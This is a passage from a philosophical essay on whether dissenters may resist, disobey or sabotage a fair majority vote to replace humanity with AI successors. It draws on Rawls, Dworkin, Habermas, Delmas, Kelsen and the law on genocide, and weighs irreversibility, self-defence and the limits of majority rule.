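Jubb regards this as a fault in Rawls, whose theory treats a political order as having either full authority or none. In Jubb's view, a government can have one kind of authority and lack another, and a justification for sit-ins may not justify sabotage. That seems right in the running case, and it fits Christiano's view that a government can lose its authority over one decision and keep it over others. So the dissenters cannot infer from the government's worst policy that they may disrupt everything it does.

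Civil disobedience also needs a shared sense of justice. Rawls allows citizens to hold quite different theories of justice, provided these lead to similar judgements and each side would judge the same way if their positions were reversed. He says the basis for civil disobedience disappears if a society splits into parts with opposed opinions on fundamental questions. A vote on replacement might reveal such a split. People who think that a greater intelligence has a better claim to the future than humanity does will not be persuaded by appeals to the value of the human species.

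The dissenters can make a narrower appeal, though. A yes voter in version A would probably object if a majority forced him to take part in a project he hated and could not survive. The dissenters can ask him to apply the same standard to them. They need to convince him only that he may not sacrifice other people's lives for something he values more, not that humanity is worth preserving.

### Dworkin and the nuclear protests

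Ronald Dworkin wanted a theory that people could use without first agreeing on who was right about the issue. In a paper for a conference of the German Social Democratic Party in Bonn in 1983, which he reprinted in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he proposed to judge disobedience by the conviction behind it. A person may break the law for three reasons:

- His conscience forbids him to obey. Before the American Civil War, some Northerners refused to hand over runaway slaves to slave-catchers.
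- He thinks that the majority is treating other people unjustly. Civil rights protesters broke segregation laws for this reason.
- He thinks that the majority is making a bad decision for everyone, including itself.

Dworkin also distinguished two ways disobedience can work. Protesters may try to persuade the majority, by making it listen to an argument or showing how strongly they feel. Or they may make a policy so slow, expensive or disruptive that the majority gives it up without having changed its mind.

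Dworkin holds that someone acting from conscience may refuse to obey immediately, since a Northerner who hands over an escaped slave today cannot undo it if the law changes next year. Someone fighting injustice should try politics and persuasion first. If neither offers realistic hope, they may use non-violent means to make the policy harder to continue, provided that these have a reasonable prospect of success and won't make matters worse. But someone who merely thinks a policy unwise may only try to persuade. Majority rule exists to settle disagreements about the common interest, and a minority that makes a policy too difficult to continue replaces the majority's view of that interest with its own.

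Dworkin then applied the theory to people who were breaking into military bases to protest against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, which they believed made nuclear war more likely. Since such a war would kill supporters and opponents alike, he classed their objection as one about bad policy. He doubted that trespassing would clarify such a complicated debate, and he regarded the attempt to make the policy more burdensome to pursue as a kind of blackmail. He concluded that this sort of disobedience was very hard to justify, whatever one thought about the missiles.

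The possible deaths of hundreds of millions of people did not change Dworkin's answer, because both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war and disagreed about how. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply in the journal Radical Philosophy that shares his title, welcomes his attempt to set aside the merits of the issue but rejects his conclusion about the missiles. Daniel Markovits, quoted in Cervera-Marzal's *Can We Disobey in Democracy?* (2021), thinks that disobedience against nuclear deterrence seems justified even though the policy lies within a democracy's authority, so liberal theories that cannot explain it must be missing something.

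Others deny that the protesters' complaint was only about policy. Michael Randle (2002), in *Direct Action*, recalls that his organisations opposed nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s because their use would be an unprecedented act of mass murder. The victims would have included people in other countries, who had no vote on British weapons. On that description, the protesters were opposing an injustice, and Dworkin's rules would allow them to do more. Randle is a partisan witness, since he went to prison for helping to organise an attempted occupation of an American airbase, but his description is at least as plausible as Dworkin's.

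Replacement is an imperfect fit for the nuclear precedent. In version A, the six million know what will happen and have chosen it, rather than miscalculated the risk of a disaster that everyone wants to avoid. A dissenter who says that they have no right to kill him is complaining of an injustice, and Dworkin's theory would let him make the programme harder to carry out if persuasion had failed. If he says instead that the end of humanity would be a terrible mistake for everyone, he is criticising a policy and may only argue. The theory thus lets him go further in resisting on his own behalf than on behalf of the species, which is reasonable because he has special standing to refuse his own death but none to decide what would be good for ten million people.

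In version C the dispute can plausibly be described as one about policy or one about justice. Supporters can say that they are choosing a better way to govern the country, while opponents can say that each of them has a right to an equal share in government. Since Dworkin's theory begins with the protesters' own convictions, dissenters who want to obstruct the transfer have an obvious motive to present their complaint as one about injustice.

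### After replacement has begun

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Peter Singer described civil disobedience as "a plea for reconsideration". To reverse the result in the running case, the dissenters need about one yes voter in six to reconsider. They have some chance of achieving this before the programme starts. Rawls thinks a community's sense of justice often shows more in the majority's inability to take the steps needed to suppress a minority than in its declarations. People who voted for version A as an idea might change their minds once they saw the police carrying their neighbours away.

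After the killing has begun, a protest that persuades the majority next month comes too late for anyone who dies this week. Delay can help even if nobody changes their mind. If the people who want to die go first, then once more than two million of them are dead, the dissenters would outnumber the remaining supporters and win a second vote. If the government kills the dissenters first, each day of delay preserves some of the votes that could stop it. Obstruction that delays the killing would then do more for democratic reconsideration than a purely symbolic protest.

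Some forms of moral pressure would not work at all against a government that had decided to replace humans. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic to protest against the race to build more powerful AI. A hunger strike puts pressure on people who would rather the striker lived, so it would be useless against a government that already intends him to die.

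Mohandas Gandhi faced a real version of this problem in November 1938, when he wrote that Jews in Germany should refuse to submit to the Nazis' discrimination but resist only non-violently, and that their suffering might move their persecutors. The philosopher Martin Buber replied that the Nazis were unlike the opponents Gandhi had faced in South Africa, and that nobody would hear of a martyr who died in a concentration camp. Gandhi favored non-violence because he thought it right in itself, not only because it might succeed, and anyone who shares that belief can consistently tell the dissenters never to use force. But if they are limited to civil disobedience because it works as an appeal, the limit cannot be justified once an appeal is impossible. Rawls himself writes that forceful resistance may later be considered if an appeal fails.

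Version B leaves more time to reconsider. Girls born just before births end could still have children into their forties, so the country would have about four decades to change its mind, although many women would lose their chance to have children much sooner. In version C, that time ends at the transfer of power. Even if all ten million people later regretted the transfer, they would no longer have the power to reverse it.

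After the transfer, dissenters could still petition the AI. Rawls describes a similar situation in which subjects who believe that their king rules by divine right can plead with him but must accept a refusal, because they have only "the right of suppliants". Civil disobedience belongs to a society in which citizens cooperate as equals and the electorate is the final court of appeal. A dissenter who blocked a road after the transfer might change nothing even if he persuaded every human who saw him, because the electorate would no longer have the final say.

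### Accepting punishment from an order that is ending

A protester who goes willingly to prison shows that he respects the legal system and wants it to continue. In version A, voters have decided to end the legal system and kill everyone who lives under it. A ten-year sentence means little if the government plans to kill the prisoner in a year, and surrendering puts him in the custody of the people he is trying to escape. Unlike Socrates, the dissenters would be showing fidelity to a state that is going to end.

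Before the programme begins, accepting arrest can still make sense. It shows the majority that the dissenters are not trying to seize power, and it may persuade voters who distrust them. But this reason lasts only while somebody can still be persuaded. Randle denies that anyone has a moral duty to accept the legal consequences of disobeying a blatantly unjust law, though he thinks there is usually a strong case for accepting them because of the effect on the public. In 1968 the historian Howard Zinn went further. He asked why a citizen should accept the result of a decision he considers immoral, and denied that obeying the wrong laws makes people more likely to respect the right ones.

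In version B the courts will function for decades, so a jailed dissenter can reasonably hope that a later government will free him. However, punishment may have the same effect as the policy. If a woman of thirty has a child in defiance of the law and spends the next fifteen years in prison, she will probably have no more children. Accepting her sentence would amount to submitting to the decision she broke the law to resist.

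Version C reverses the usual relation between protesters and the constitution. Before the transfer, the dissenters are defending government by citizens, while the majority is using its constitutional power to abolish it. Dissenters who go to prison for blocking the transfer can truthfully say that they are loyal to the existing order. Velasco (2016), in *Revitalizing democracy through civil disobedience*, notes that Germany's constitution is unusual in recognising a right of resistance, which covers attempts to abolish the constitutional order. The constitution in the running case has no such clause and allows the vote, so the dissenters would have to appeal to the principle behind it rather than its text.

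After the transfer, a dissenter who accepts punishment accepts it from the AI. Rawls says that a militant may avoid the penalty partly because submitting to it would recognise a constitution he rejects. A dissenter who denies that the AI has any right to govern him has the same reason to avoid punishment. If he comes to accept the new system and objects only to one of its laws, he can return to civil disobedience.

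### Delmas on uncivil disobedience

The philosopher Candice Delmas doubts that protesters need to be civil, even in an ordinary democracy. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018) she argues that the duties people usually cite in favour of obeying the law, such as the duty to support justice and the duty to rescue people in danger, can also require them to resist it. Sometimes they may do so in ways Rawls would not count as civil, by acting secretly, evading punishment, giving offence or even using force. But she holds that resisters must still respect other people's interests, including their interest in not being injured.

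Delmas's supporters think Rawls's theory covers too little. Crooked Timber's *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) points out that people resist in many ways that fall outside the theory, including whistle-blowing, strikes, sabotage and illegal help to people in need, and that we do not live in the nearly just society the theory assumes. Delmas extended her argument to supposedly legitimate liberal democracies in a chapter of *Protest and Dissent*. She holds that uncivil disobedience can do much of what civil disobedience does, and can also achieve and express valuable things that civil disobedience cannot.

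The retired nurse who hides her neighbour in the cellar, for example, breaks the law in secret and isn't trying to send anyone a message. If she gave the authorities fair notice, as a civil disobedient should, they would come and kill him. Randle mentions a historical parallel, the secret evacuation of most of Denmark's Jews to neutral Sweden in 1943. Rawls calls secret law-breaking of this kind "conscientious evasion" and distinguishes it from civil disobedience, so he would not have to condemn the nurse. But a rule that restricted dissenters to civil disobedience would forbid what she does, which makes it unacceptable in version A. The middle position therefore has to rest on a rule against attacking people, without requiring openness or willingness to be punished.

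Some philosophers reply to Delmas that she gives up the word "civil" too easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Scheuerman counts Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance as civil disobedience because Snowden, though he took the documents secretly, later claimed responsibility and explained his reasons. The nurse could do the same once her neighbour was safe. The dispute is partly about terminology, but the choice of word matters because the public tends to be more sympathetic to protests it regards as non-violent.

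A more serious reply is that everyone can claim the same permission. Cervera-Marzal reports the objection, much like Christiano's, that disobeying a fair majority decision amounts to claiming a private veto. Randle, who defends direct action, worries that opponents will copy it with fewer scruples, and he cites assaults and murders by American anti-abortion activists. If the dissenters sabotage replacement and win, supporters of replacement may sabotage whatever policy follows. Delmas can answer that only people who are in fact resisting an injustice have this permission, however sincere others may be. That is a good answer in principle, but it won't restrain people who wrongly believe they have the permission.

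Many defences of coercive protest also rely on inequality. Aitchison argues in *Domination and Disobedience* that protesters who may only try to persuade will be helpless against people whose power and material interests give them no reason to listen. Velasco quotes the Hungarian philosopher Agnes Heller, who thought that a dominant group will not hear an argument unless it is forced to pay attention. In the running case, both sides have had a full hearing and every citizen has had an equal vote, so the argument from inequality is weaker than it would be in most real democracies. Delmas's argument from the duty to rescue does not depend on unequal power, and it applies in version A however fairly the majority decided.

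### What counts as violence

After the Montgomery bus boycott, Martin Luther King concluded that appeals to conscience were not enough without "some form of constructive coercive power". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him against theorists such as David Lefkowitz and Kimberley Brownlee, who hold that civil disobedients may only persuade. A boycott costs a business money even if it doesn't persuade the owner, yet it injures nobody. Protesters can therefore coerce people without violence, so a rule against violence does not by itself forbid a blockade.

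Damage to property is harder to classify. Many scholars count it as violence, either because they regard property as an extension of its owner or because they expect people who attack things to go on to attack their owners. Others, including Scheuerman, think non-violent protesters may cause minor damage that is clearly connected to their message. Delmas treats property damage as a third category, neither violent nor non-violent, which needs its own moral assessment. Her approach makes the best sense of the examples. Burning one's own draft card and burning a cross to terrify a Black family both destroy property, but only the cross burning threatens anyone.

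Juries and governments have also differed over sabotage. In 1996 a Liverpool jury acquitted four women who had damaged a fighter-bomber bound for Indonesia. In July 2025 the British government banned the group Palestine Action under terrorism law after activists damaged two military aircraft at an airbase, and the group's co-founder challenged the ban in court. British law can treat serious damage to property for a political cause as terrorism even if nobody is injured. The dissenters can therefore expect the majority to call their sabotage violence, but a legal label does not determine whether damaging a machine is morally like injuring a person.

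Non-violent acts can also do more harm than violent ones. Joseph Raz pointed out that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do far more harm than minor vandalism.

### Strikes, blockades and sabotage in the running case

All these authors would allow an engineer to stop working on the programme in version A, and Dworkin would regard his refusal as an act of conscience. A general strike aims to cause enough disruption to end the programme, so it needs more justification. Dworkin would accept a strike against injustice if persuasion was hopeless, but not one against bad policy. Randle thinks the case for coercive action grows stronger as an issue becomes more serious and urgent. He would have supported a general strike to stop Britain's attack on Egypt in 1956, so he would presumably support one against version A. In every version the strikers would need to keep hospitals and food supplies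 running, since patients and children have done nothing to deserve the harm.

A blockade may be largely symbolic. About 700 people took part in one at the Faslane nuclear submarine base in Scotland in February 2001, and the police arrested about half of them. Rawls could accept a short sit-down of this kind as a way of addressing the public, but he distinguishes civil disobedience from obstruction, so a blockade that stopped the programme would fall outside his definition. He might still permit such a blockade in version A, where his usual limits do not apply. Dworkin would allow it in that version under the same conditions as the strike. Lefkowitz and Brownlee would have to say that it was no longer civil disobedience, but that would not settle whether it was wrong.

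The dissenters should also consider whom they are blocking. They have a much better case for blocking the vehicles officials use to collect people who refuse than for closing a building where willing people go to die. In version C, any blockade would obstruct both groups, so it would also frustrate what the six million want for themselves.

Rawls would not count sabotage meant to disable the programme as civil disobedience. Randle accepts some controlled damage to weapons for the message it conveys, but he calls it an illusion that protesters could disarm Britain by dismantling the weapons themselves, so he has little reason to support damage that works only by stopping a machine. He does say, however, that an ethnic minority under systematic violent attack by the state could use the minimum force necessary to defend itself. If he would let the dissenters in version A use force against the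 officials attacking them, he could hardly forbid them to break the officials' equipment. Delmas would allow sabotage that prevented a grave injustice without endangering people. Dworkin requires non-violent means, so his answer depends on whether property damage counts as violence.

Sabotage has narrower support in the other two versions. In version B, damaging equipment meant for forced sterilisations protects people from an assault, but wrecking a public records office mostly harms citizens who need their records. In version C, the systems that will govern the country may already run its hospitals and power supply. Disabling them could then kill patients, in which case the middle position would forbid the sabotage for the same reason it forbids attacking the guard.

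## Whether a decision that cannot be reversed can bind the losers

A party that loses an election usually accepts the result and prepares for the next one. It has a reason to obey even a government it despises, because it will want the same obedience when it wins. The dissenters could not hope to win later under versions A and C, since nobody is left to vote after A and votes decide nothing after C. Version B leaves about four decades to change course before it too is final. If the duty to accept defeat depends on the chance of a later victory, the dissenters may have no such duty.

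### Missiles and nuclear waste in West Germany

West Germans argued about this question in the early 1980s. In 1979 the NATO governments had agreed to station the American missiles that Dworkin later wrote about, unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The talks failed, and on 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment by 286 votes to 226. Hundreds of thousands of people had demonstrated against it that autumn, and some had sat down in front of the missile base at Mutlangen. Other campaigners opposed nuclear power stations, whose waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Elected majorities supported both policies, but the protesters replied that an ordinary majority had no right to decide such things, since no later majority could undo a nuclear war or make the waste harmless.

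The philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1985) defended the blockaders in *Civil Disobedience: Litmus Test for the Democratic Constitutional State*, first published in German in 1983. He saw majority rule as a substitute for agreement. People lack the time and information to argue until everyone is convinced, so they vote, and the losers can treat the result as provisional while the argument continues. He found this persuasive only if no minority is bound to lose because birth and culture divide it from the rest, and if the majority makes no decisions it cannot reverse. Smith (2008), in *Civil Disobedience and Social Power*, quotes his phrase "momentous decisions of an irreversible nature" and takes him to expect such decisions to come close to what an ideal discussion would have produced.

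Habermas drew a modest conclusion from this and kept Rawls's main restrictions on civil disobedience. He asked the authorities to treat protesters more leniently than ordinary offenders, but he did not want to make their protests legal, because a protest that carried no personal risk would lose some of its moral seriousness. Cervera-Marzal places him beside Rawls in the moderate camp, and Thomassen quotes his view that a self-confident democracy regards civil disobedience as a normal and necessary part of its political culture. In his essay, irreversibility helps to excuse a symbolic offence such as sitting in a road. It does not cancel the duty to obey or permit anyone to disable a missile, so his argument does not support forcible resistance.

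*An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), edited by the political scientists Guggenberger and Offe (1984), collects the wider German debate. In his own essay, Claus Offe asks whether majority decisions create legitimacy. He later reprinted it in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (Offe 2003). In the foreword to that book, he writes that every political institution comes with reasons for obeying it, and that those reasons rest on assumptions about the society it operates in. If the assumptions turn out to be false, he argues, the institution's claim to bind people weakens.

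One assumption behind majority rule is that a later majority can correct an earlier one. Andrae's *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017) quotes Offe's remark that nuclear waste will shape the lives of future generations for millennia like a fact of nature. Offe put military and armaments decisions in the same class. He also pointed out that the classic defence of majority rule assumed a nation with a common fate, whose members felt united by shared traditions. Both assumptions hold less well for replacement than they did for the missiles. The two sides in the running case disagree even about whether the successors would be part of their community.

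Even if irreversibility weakens the majority's claim to bind the losers, some claim remains, and Offe looked for a remedy in democratic procedure. He suggested that citizens decide by majority vote which questions a simple majority should settle. The dissenters could ask for a vote on whether 60 per cent is enough for a decision of this kind, and some people who voted yes might well agree that it is not. But if most voters think 60 per cent is enough, Offe's remedy offers the dissenters nothing more.

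Unlike Christiano's persistent minority, which loses one vote after another, the dissenters lose once and cannot try again. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, names two preconditions for outvoted minorities to accept majority decisions: a collective identity and a calculation of their own interests. The hope of winning later is part of that calculation. Without that hope or a common identity, four million people are unlikely to accept the result. This is a good reason to expect resistance, but it does not show that they are entitled to resist.

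### Ordinary decisions that nobody can undo

Democracies make some decisions that cannot be reversed, so the political scientist Adam Przeworski's claim that the essential feature of democracy is "that nothing is decided definitively" is not literally true. Andrae gives war as the extreme case, because nobody can bring back the dead. He also mentions the euro, which the president of the European Central Bank called irreversible in 2012, and the 1976 law that gave German workers more seats on company boards, which one jurist thought nobody would ever repeal in practice. Dams are a less clear example than they seem. In 1913 Congress let San Francisco flood the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite National Park. The valley is still under water, but people were still arguing about it in 2012, when the city's voters rejected a plan to study how to drain it.

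Smith gives two reasons for not exempting irreversible decisions from majority rule. First, a country often has to decide, and a vote may be the only fair and feasible method, provided that basic rights are secure and the debate has been reasonably free. Second, he accepts Thomassen's point that people disagree about which decisions are irreversible. The missiles are an example. The United States withdrew and destroyed them under a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union. The protesters were right that nobody could reverse a nuclear war, but the vote of November 1983 did not start one. Germany also closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, though it still has the waste.

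Smith's first reason does not apply to versions A and C, since neither leaves basic rights secure. The country also does not have to choose between replacement and another emergency measure, because it can carry on as it is. The second reason barely applies to version A, where nobody doubts that the result is final. In version C, supporters might say that a benevolent AI would return power if people asked for it. If they could show this, the decision would be reversible, but the proposal on the ballot was to transfer power permanently.

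Andrae distinguishes a revisable decision, which a later majority can repeal, from one whose consequences are reversible. Democracies often make revisable decisions that have lasting consequences. Voters who regret a war cannot bring back the dead soldiers, but they can end the fighting, dismiss the government and support the widows. Andrae adds that a strictly irreversible decision removes many of a society's options, but not necessarily all of them. Version A leaves no options and nobody to choose between them. In version C, people may still have many options in their private lives, but they cannot choose a different government.

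A deeper objection is that a decision can bind the losers even if they may not personally get another chance to win. A woman of ninety who votes against a new tax and loses still has to pay it, though she may not live to see another election. A more defensible version of the argument says that the losers' *cause* must be able to win later, through other people who share their views. Once version A or C is complete, the dissenters' cause, unlike the woman's, cannot win in this way.

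Even this version of the argument removes only one reason to comply. Singer's argument from compromise depends partly on the losers getting another chance, but Waldron and Christiano rely mainly on each person having an equal say at the time of the vote, which the dissenters had. The dissenters must still show that an equal say in one vote cannot justify ending everyone's say in later decisions.

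Italy shows that permanence alone does not justify forcible resistance. In June 1946 Italians voted by about 54 per cent to 46 to replace their monarchy with a republic. Monarchists disputed how the majority should be calculated, and *Die Mehrheitsregel* (Bobbio 1984), a chapter in Guggenberger and Offe's volume, calls the arguments of the jurist who opposed the court's ruling weighty and well founded. The new constitution then ruled out any amendment to the republican form of government. The monarchists had lost for good, by a smaller margin than the dissenters in the running case, yet few people would say that this entitled them to fight. They kept their lives and their votes, could go on winning seats in parliament, and could still contest every question except the monarchy.

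### Who decides, and what Kelsen would let sink

Some West German protesters went further than Habermas. Zippelius (1987), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, reports their view that citizens have agreed to majority rule only for normal conditions. On this view, the duty to obey lapses when a minority believes that fundamental interests such as survival, freedom or human dignity are at stake.

Zippelius, a German legal philosopher, argues that a majority decision can bind the losers even when it cannot be reversed. He says a country needs a binding procedure most of all for questions of existence, because people rarely fight civil wars over minor ones. If the majority may not decide, then some individual or minority must, and its only claim to authority is its belief that it knows better. Others can believe the same of themselves, so the result would be a war between faiths or the rule of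 whichever faith won.

His objection is a strong argument against a general exemption for any group that thinks its survival is at stake. In the 1980s, many opponents of the missiles sincerely thought theirs was, and so did many people who wanted the missiles as a deterrent. But Zippelius also sets a limit on majority rule. He bases majority rule on the idea that each person's moral judgement deserves equal respect, and concludes that a majority cannot legitimately abolish this premise of its own power. It has to preserve everyone's continuing and equal right to take part in decisions. Versions A and C both violate that limit, whatever the dissenters believe.

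The same limit is also a reply to supporters of version C who say that democracies already put some things beyond voters' reach. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or human dignity, but this clause prevents today's majority from taking the vote away from future citizens, as version C would.

Zippelius insists that anyone who cannot accept the political order must in principle be free to leave, though he does not say that a minority may use force to uphold the limit. A government that let the dissenters emigrate would take much less from them. Abroad, they could escape with their lives in version A, have children in version B, and perhaps gain a vote in version C. Their complaint about an irreversible loss would then apply mainly to their country and to those who could not leave. But a right to leave is of little use to four million people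 if no other country lets them in.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen raised a harder objection in a 1932 essay on the defence of democracy, published shortly before the Nazis took power. He held that a democracy that maintains itself by force against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy, and that democrats must not turn to dictatorship to save it. He wrote that they should stay loyal to their flag even when the ship is sinking, keeping the hope that the ideal of freedom cannot be destroyed and will one day revive.

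Kelsen's argument applies directly to version C. If the dissenters stopped the transfer by force and kept the old constitution in place indefinitely, four million people would be imposing a form of government on six million, and they could not honestly call that democracy. The argument applies less to version A, where a dissenter who fights off the people sent to kill him is defending his life and need not claim to speak for democracy.

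Kelsen's consolation, though, requires somebody to survive the loss of democracy and be able to restore it. German democracy did revive, after a world war that killed tens of millions of people and with foreign armies occupying the country. After version A, nobody would be left to revive democracy. After version C, people might long for self-government as passionately as Kelsen hoped, but they would have no means of getting it back from an AI that held all public power.

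Dissenters can also draw on Kelsen's case for majority rule. In *The Essence and Value of Democracy* he argued that majority rule leaves as few people as possible living under an order they reject. That holds over time only if the order can change when opinion does. Suppose version C goes ahead, and twenty years later seven million of the ten million want it undone. The vote would then be keeping most people under an order they reject, the outcome Kelsen valued majority rule for preventing. In the book's second edition (1929), he also accepted qualified majorities as a protection for minorities. A two-thirds requirement, common for constitutional amendments, would have defeated replacement in the running case.

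### What waiting costs

Supporters of replacement can say that refusal is irreversible too. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that humanity forgoes about 10²⁹ potential lives for every second it delays settling space. His figure counts simulated minds and assumes that civilisation could eventually use the energy of all the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies. Someone might conclude that even a year spent on a second vote would be a catastrophe if they expect AI successors to use those stars better than humans could.

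Bostrom drew almost the opposite conclusion. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while a disaster that ends civilisation wastes all of it. He estimated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in a hundred million. He was not writing about replacement, but its supporters face a similar risk, because successors that felt nothing, or valued nothing worth having, would waste as much as extinction would. A decade of further study and a second vote could easily reduce that risk by more than one in a hundred million.

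If the country waited, elderly supporters might die without seeing the successors they had hoped for, and another country might build its own successors first. These are real losses, but the survivors could vote again on what to do about them. The country can reconsider a refusal every few years, but not a completed replacement. The dissenters could no longer use this argument if they made their own victory permanent, for instance by banning all future votes on the subject.

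Repeated votes favour the supporters of replacement, however, because they have to win only once. Suppose the country votes twenty times, and each vote has an independent 10 per cent chance of going in favour. The chance of at least one vote in favour is about 88 per cent, so a country could carry out an irreversible policy because of one unusual result. If it required two successive votes in favour, the chance of approval would fall to about 16 per cent. This is a strong argument for requiring a second vote to confirm the decision, and it does not depend on any view about the value of humanity.

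Irreversibility stops helping the dissenters once support for replacement proves stable. In the running case, support may hold at 60 per cent. If the majority wins again five years later, after a full debate, continuing to ask for one more vote turns the dissenters' request for delay into a veto. They may have good grounds for a veto, such as Locke's claim that no majority may dispose of other people's lives, but those grounds would be just as good if the decision were reversible.

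### How much irreversibility proves in each version

The dissenters' main objection to version A is that nobody has the right to kill them without their consent. They could still make this objection if the successors could reliably revive the dead after a century. A dissenter's claim to defend himself comes from the attack, and the irreversibility of death only makes that claim more urgent, because his remedies have to work before the killing starts.

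Irreversibility gives the dissenters a different kind of argument about those who voted yes. Laws on assisted dying often require people to confirm their choice. Oregon's law normally requires two spoken requests at least fifteen days apart. A vote by six million people to die deserves at least as much care, because anyone who dies in the first week loses the chance to reconsider. This justifies delaying the deaths of the willing, but not permanently refusing to let them die.

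In version B the country has time for about ten elections, held every four years, before the decision is final. The dissenters can campaign in all of them, so irreversibility gives them no case for using force on the country's behalf in the early years. But their chances of winning would probably decline, because no new voters come of age after the eighteenth year and those who might still want children make up a smaller share of the electorate at each election. Andrae would call this factual irreversibility, in which a society could still reverse a decision in principle but the burden of doing so would be prohibitive. The case for a binding second vote is therefore strongest early on, while many voters can still have children.

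A repeal after ten years would not help a woman who is already forty and wants a child. This irreversibility supports exempting her immediately, but it does not entitle her to stop other people from choosing to be childless.

Irreversibility matters most in version C, because permanence accounts for most of what the dissenters lose. If the AI governed for ten years and then reliably returned power, their grievance would be comparable to that of people living under a bad government, and they would normally have to wait it out. *Die Mehrheit entscheidet* (2021), an article on the limits of majority rule, holds that what a decision demands of the minority must be proportionate. A majority that could try rule by AI for ten years but insists on permanence from the first day is asking for more than it needs. However, if nobody can ensure that the AI would give up power, starting a trial is as final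 as a permanent transfer.

The dissenters in version C can therefore demand that the government postpone the transfer, hold a second vote and require more than a simple majority. If the government refuses all of this, they have a reason to obstruct the final step for as long as it takes to hold that vote. Irreversibility does not give them a reason to obstruct it forever or take over the government, since either would deprive the six million of the say that the dissenters want to keep. It also does not show that they may injure anyone to get a second vote. If they lose that vote, they must either stand aside or find a reason to resist that does not depend on the decision being irreversible.

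## Whether force is justified when no one is killed

Dissenters who lose a second vote need a complaint that does not depend on the decision being permanent. In version A they have one, because officials are coming to kill them. No one is killed in versions B and C, so the dissenters have to say what else they would be defending and how much harm they may do to defend it.

### Two ways to end births

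The majority in version B could forbid everyone to have children and make the dissenters obey, or its members could stop having children themselves and leave the dissenters alone. Forcing the dissenters to obey wrongs living people. If the majority only stops having children itself, most of the country's family lines will end, but nobody has coerced anyone.

The case against compulsion is almost as strong as the case against killing. David Rodin (2014), in *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, lists the interests that people may defend with lethal force in ordinary life. Besides life, they include freedom from slavery, a permanent home, and protection from serious bodily attacks such as torture, rape or the loss of a limb. Seth Lazar (2014), in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, cites a similar list from the Model Penal Code, an American draft code that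 allows deadly force against death, serious bodily injury, forcible rape and kidnapping, and counts the lasting loss of an organ's function as serious injury. Forced sterilisation belongs on both lists. If officials are holding a woman down for the operation and no lesser force will stop them, she may use lethal force against them.

China has used this kind of compulsion on a large scale. In 1983 alone, its family-planning campaign carried out about twenty million sterilisations, many of them forced.

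Milder ways of enforcing a ban justify less force in response. A fine for an unauthorised birth involves no physical attack. A removable contraceptive implant is a smaller injury than sterilisation, though a woman of forty-two may be unable to conceive by the time it is removed. If officials take a baby away after birth, the parents can claim to be protecting a child who already exists, which is a much better ground for force than a wish to have one.

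### What the Genocide Convention forbids

Article II(d) of the Genocide Convention (1948) covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". In 1998 the international tribunal for Rwanda said that these measures include sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage. But they are genocide only if the people responsible intend to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such.

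The requirement of intent narrows the article considerably. China's one-child policy prevented a great many births, but its purpose was to slow population growth, not to end the nation. But in 2021 an unofficial tribunal in London found that China's measures to prevent births among the Uyghurs were genocide, because it concluded that the government intended to destroy part of that group.

Compulsory version B fits the article better than the one-child policy does, because its stated aim is to prevent a next generation. However, the dissenters share a political opinion, and the Convention does not protect political groups. Their nation is a protected group, but the majority wants it to end because its members are human, not because of their nationality, so a court might doubt that anyone meant to destroy the nation "as such". Courts have also been reluctant to say that a people committed genocide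 against itself. In 2018 the tribunal for Cambodia convicted two Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide against the country's Vietnamese minority, but treated the far more numerous deaths of ordinary Cambodians as crimes against humanity.

Voluntary childlessness hardly fits the article, since six million people who decide not to have children impose nothing on anyone. Even a government campaign that persuaded them all would not be "imposing" a measure if they could ignore it without penalty. Where the article does apply, it creates a crime and obliges states to prevent it, but it does not permit private citizens to fight. A woman resisting sterilisation does better to rely on her right to her own body.

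### Force on behalf of a family line

Suppose the majority chooses abstention. Ruth is sixty-eight and voted no. Her only son voted yes and will have no children, so her family line ends with him. She may mind this more than anything else the vote could have done to her. Locke gives her little help, since he defended children's claim to inherit but never a right to have descendants.

Ruth's loss is hard to treat as a ground for force, because damaging machines would not give her a grandchild. Force could do that only by making her son and a woman become parents against their will, which is as bad as sterilising them. Romania tried something close to this in 1966, when it banned most abortions to raise the birth rate. Births nearly doubled the following year, then fell as women found illegal ways round the ban. Around ten thousand women are thought to have died from unsafe abortions before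 the policy ended in 1989.

Voluntary version B would also not bring about replacement unless the dissenters gave up having children too. There are four million of them, about as many adults as live in New Zealand, which is plenty to keep a society going. They would face a heavy burden because their children would have to support several million childless old people. That is a good reason to demand higher taxes or savings from the majority now, but a government can settle such a demand without anyone using force.

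The dissenters might say instead that they are acting for the children the six million would have had. Ordinary morality lets people use force to protect others, including people not yet born. If a man buries a bomb timed to explode in two hundred years, someone may use force to stop him today to protect whoever will be living there. But those people will exist whether or not he is stopped, whereas the children of the six million will exist only if their parents have them. If the parents don't, there is nobody whom the decision has deprived of anything.

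Deciding whether to have children is an identity-affecting act, meaning it determines which people, if any, will exist. On most theories of self-defence, such acts rarely make anyone liable to harm, because they rarely wrong anyone.

### Liability without a victim

Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, think those theories are mistaken. They compare two principles:

- The Wrong Restriction: a person is liable to defensive harm for an act only if the act would wrong someone.
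- The Impermissibility Restriction: a person is liable to defensive harm for an act only if the act would be impermissible, all things considered.

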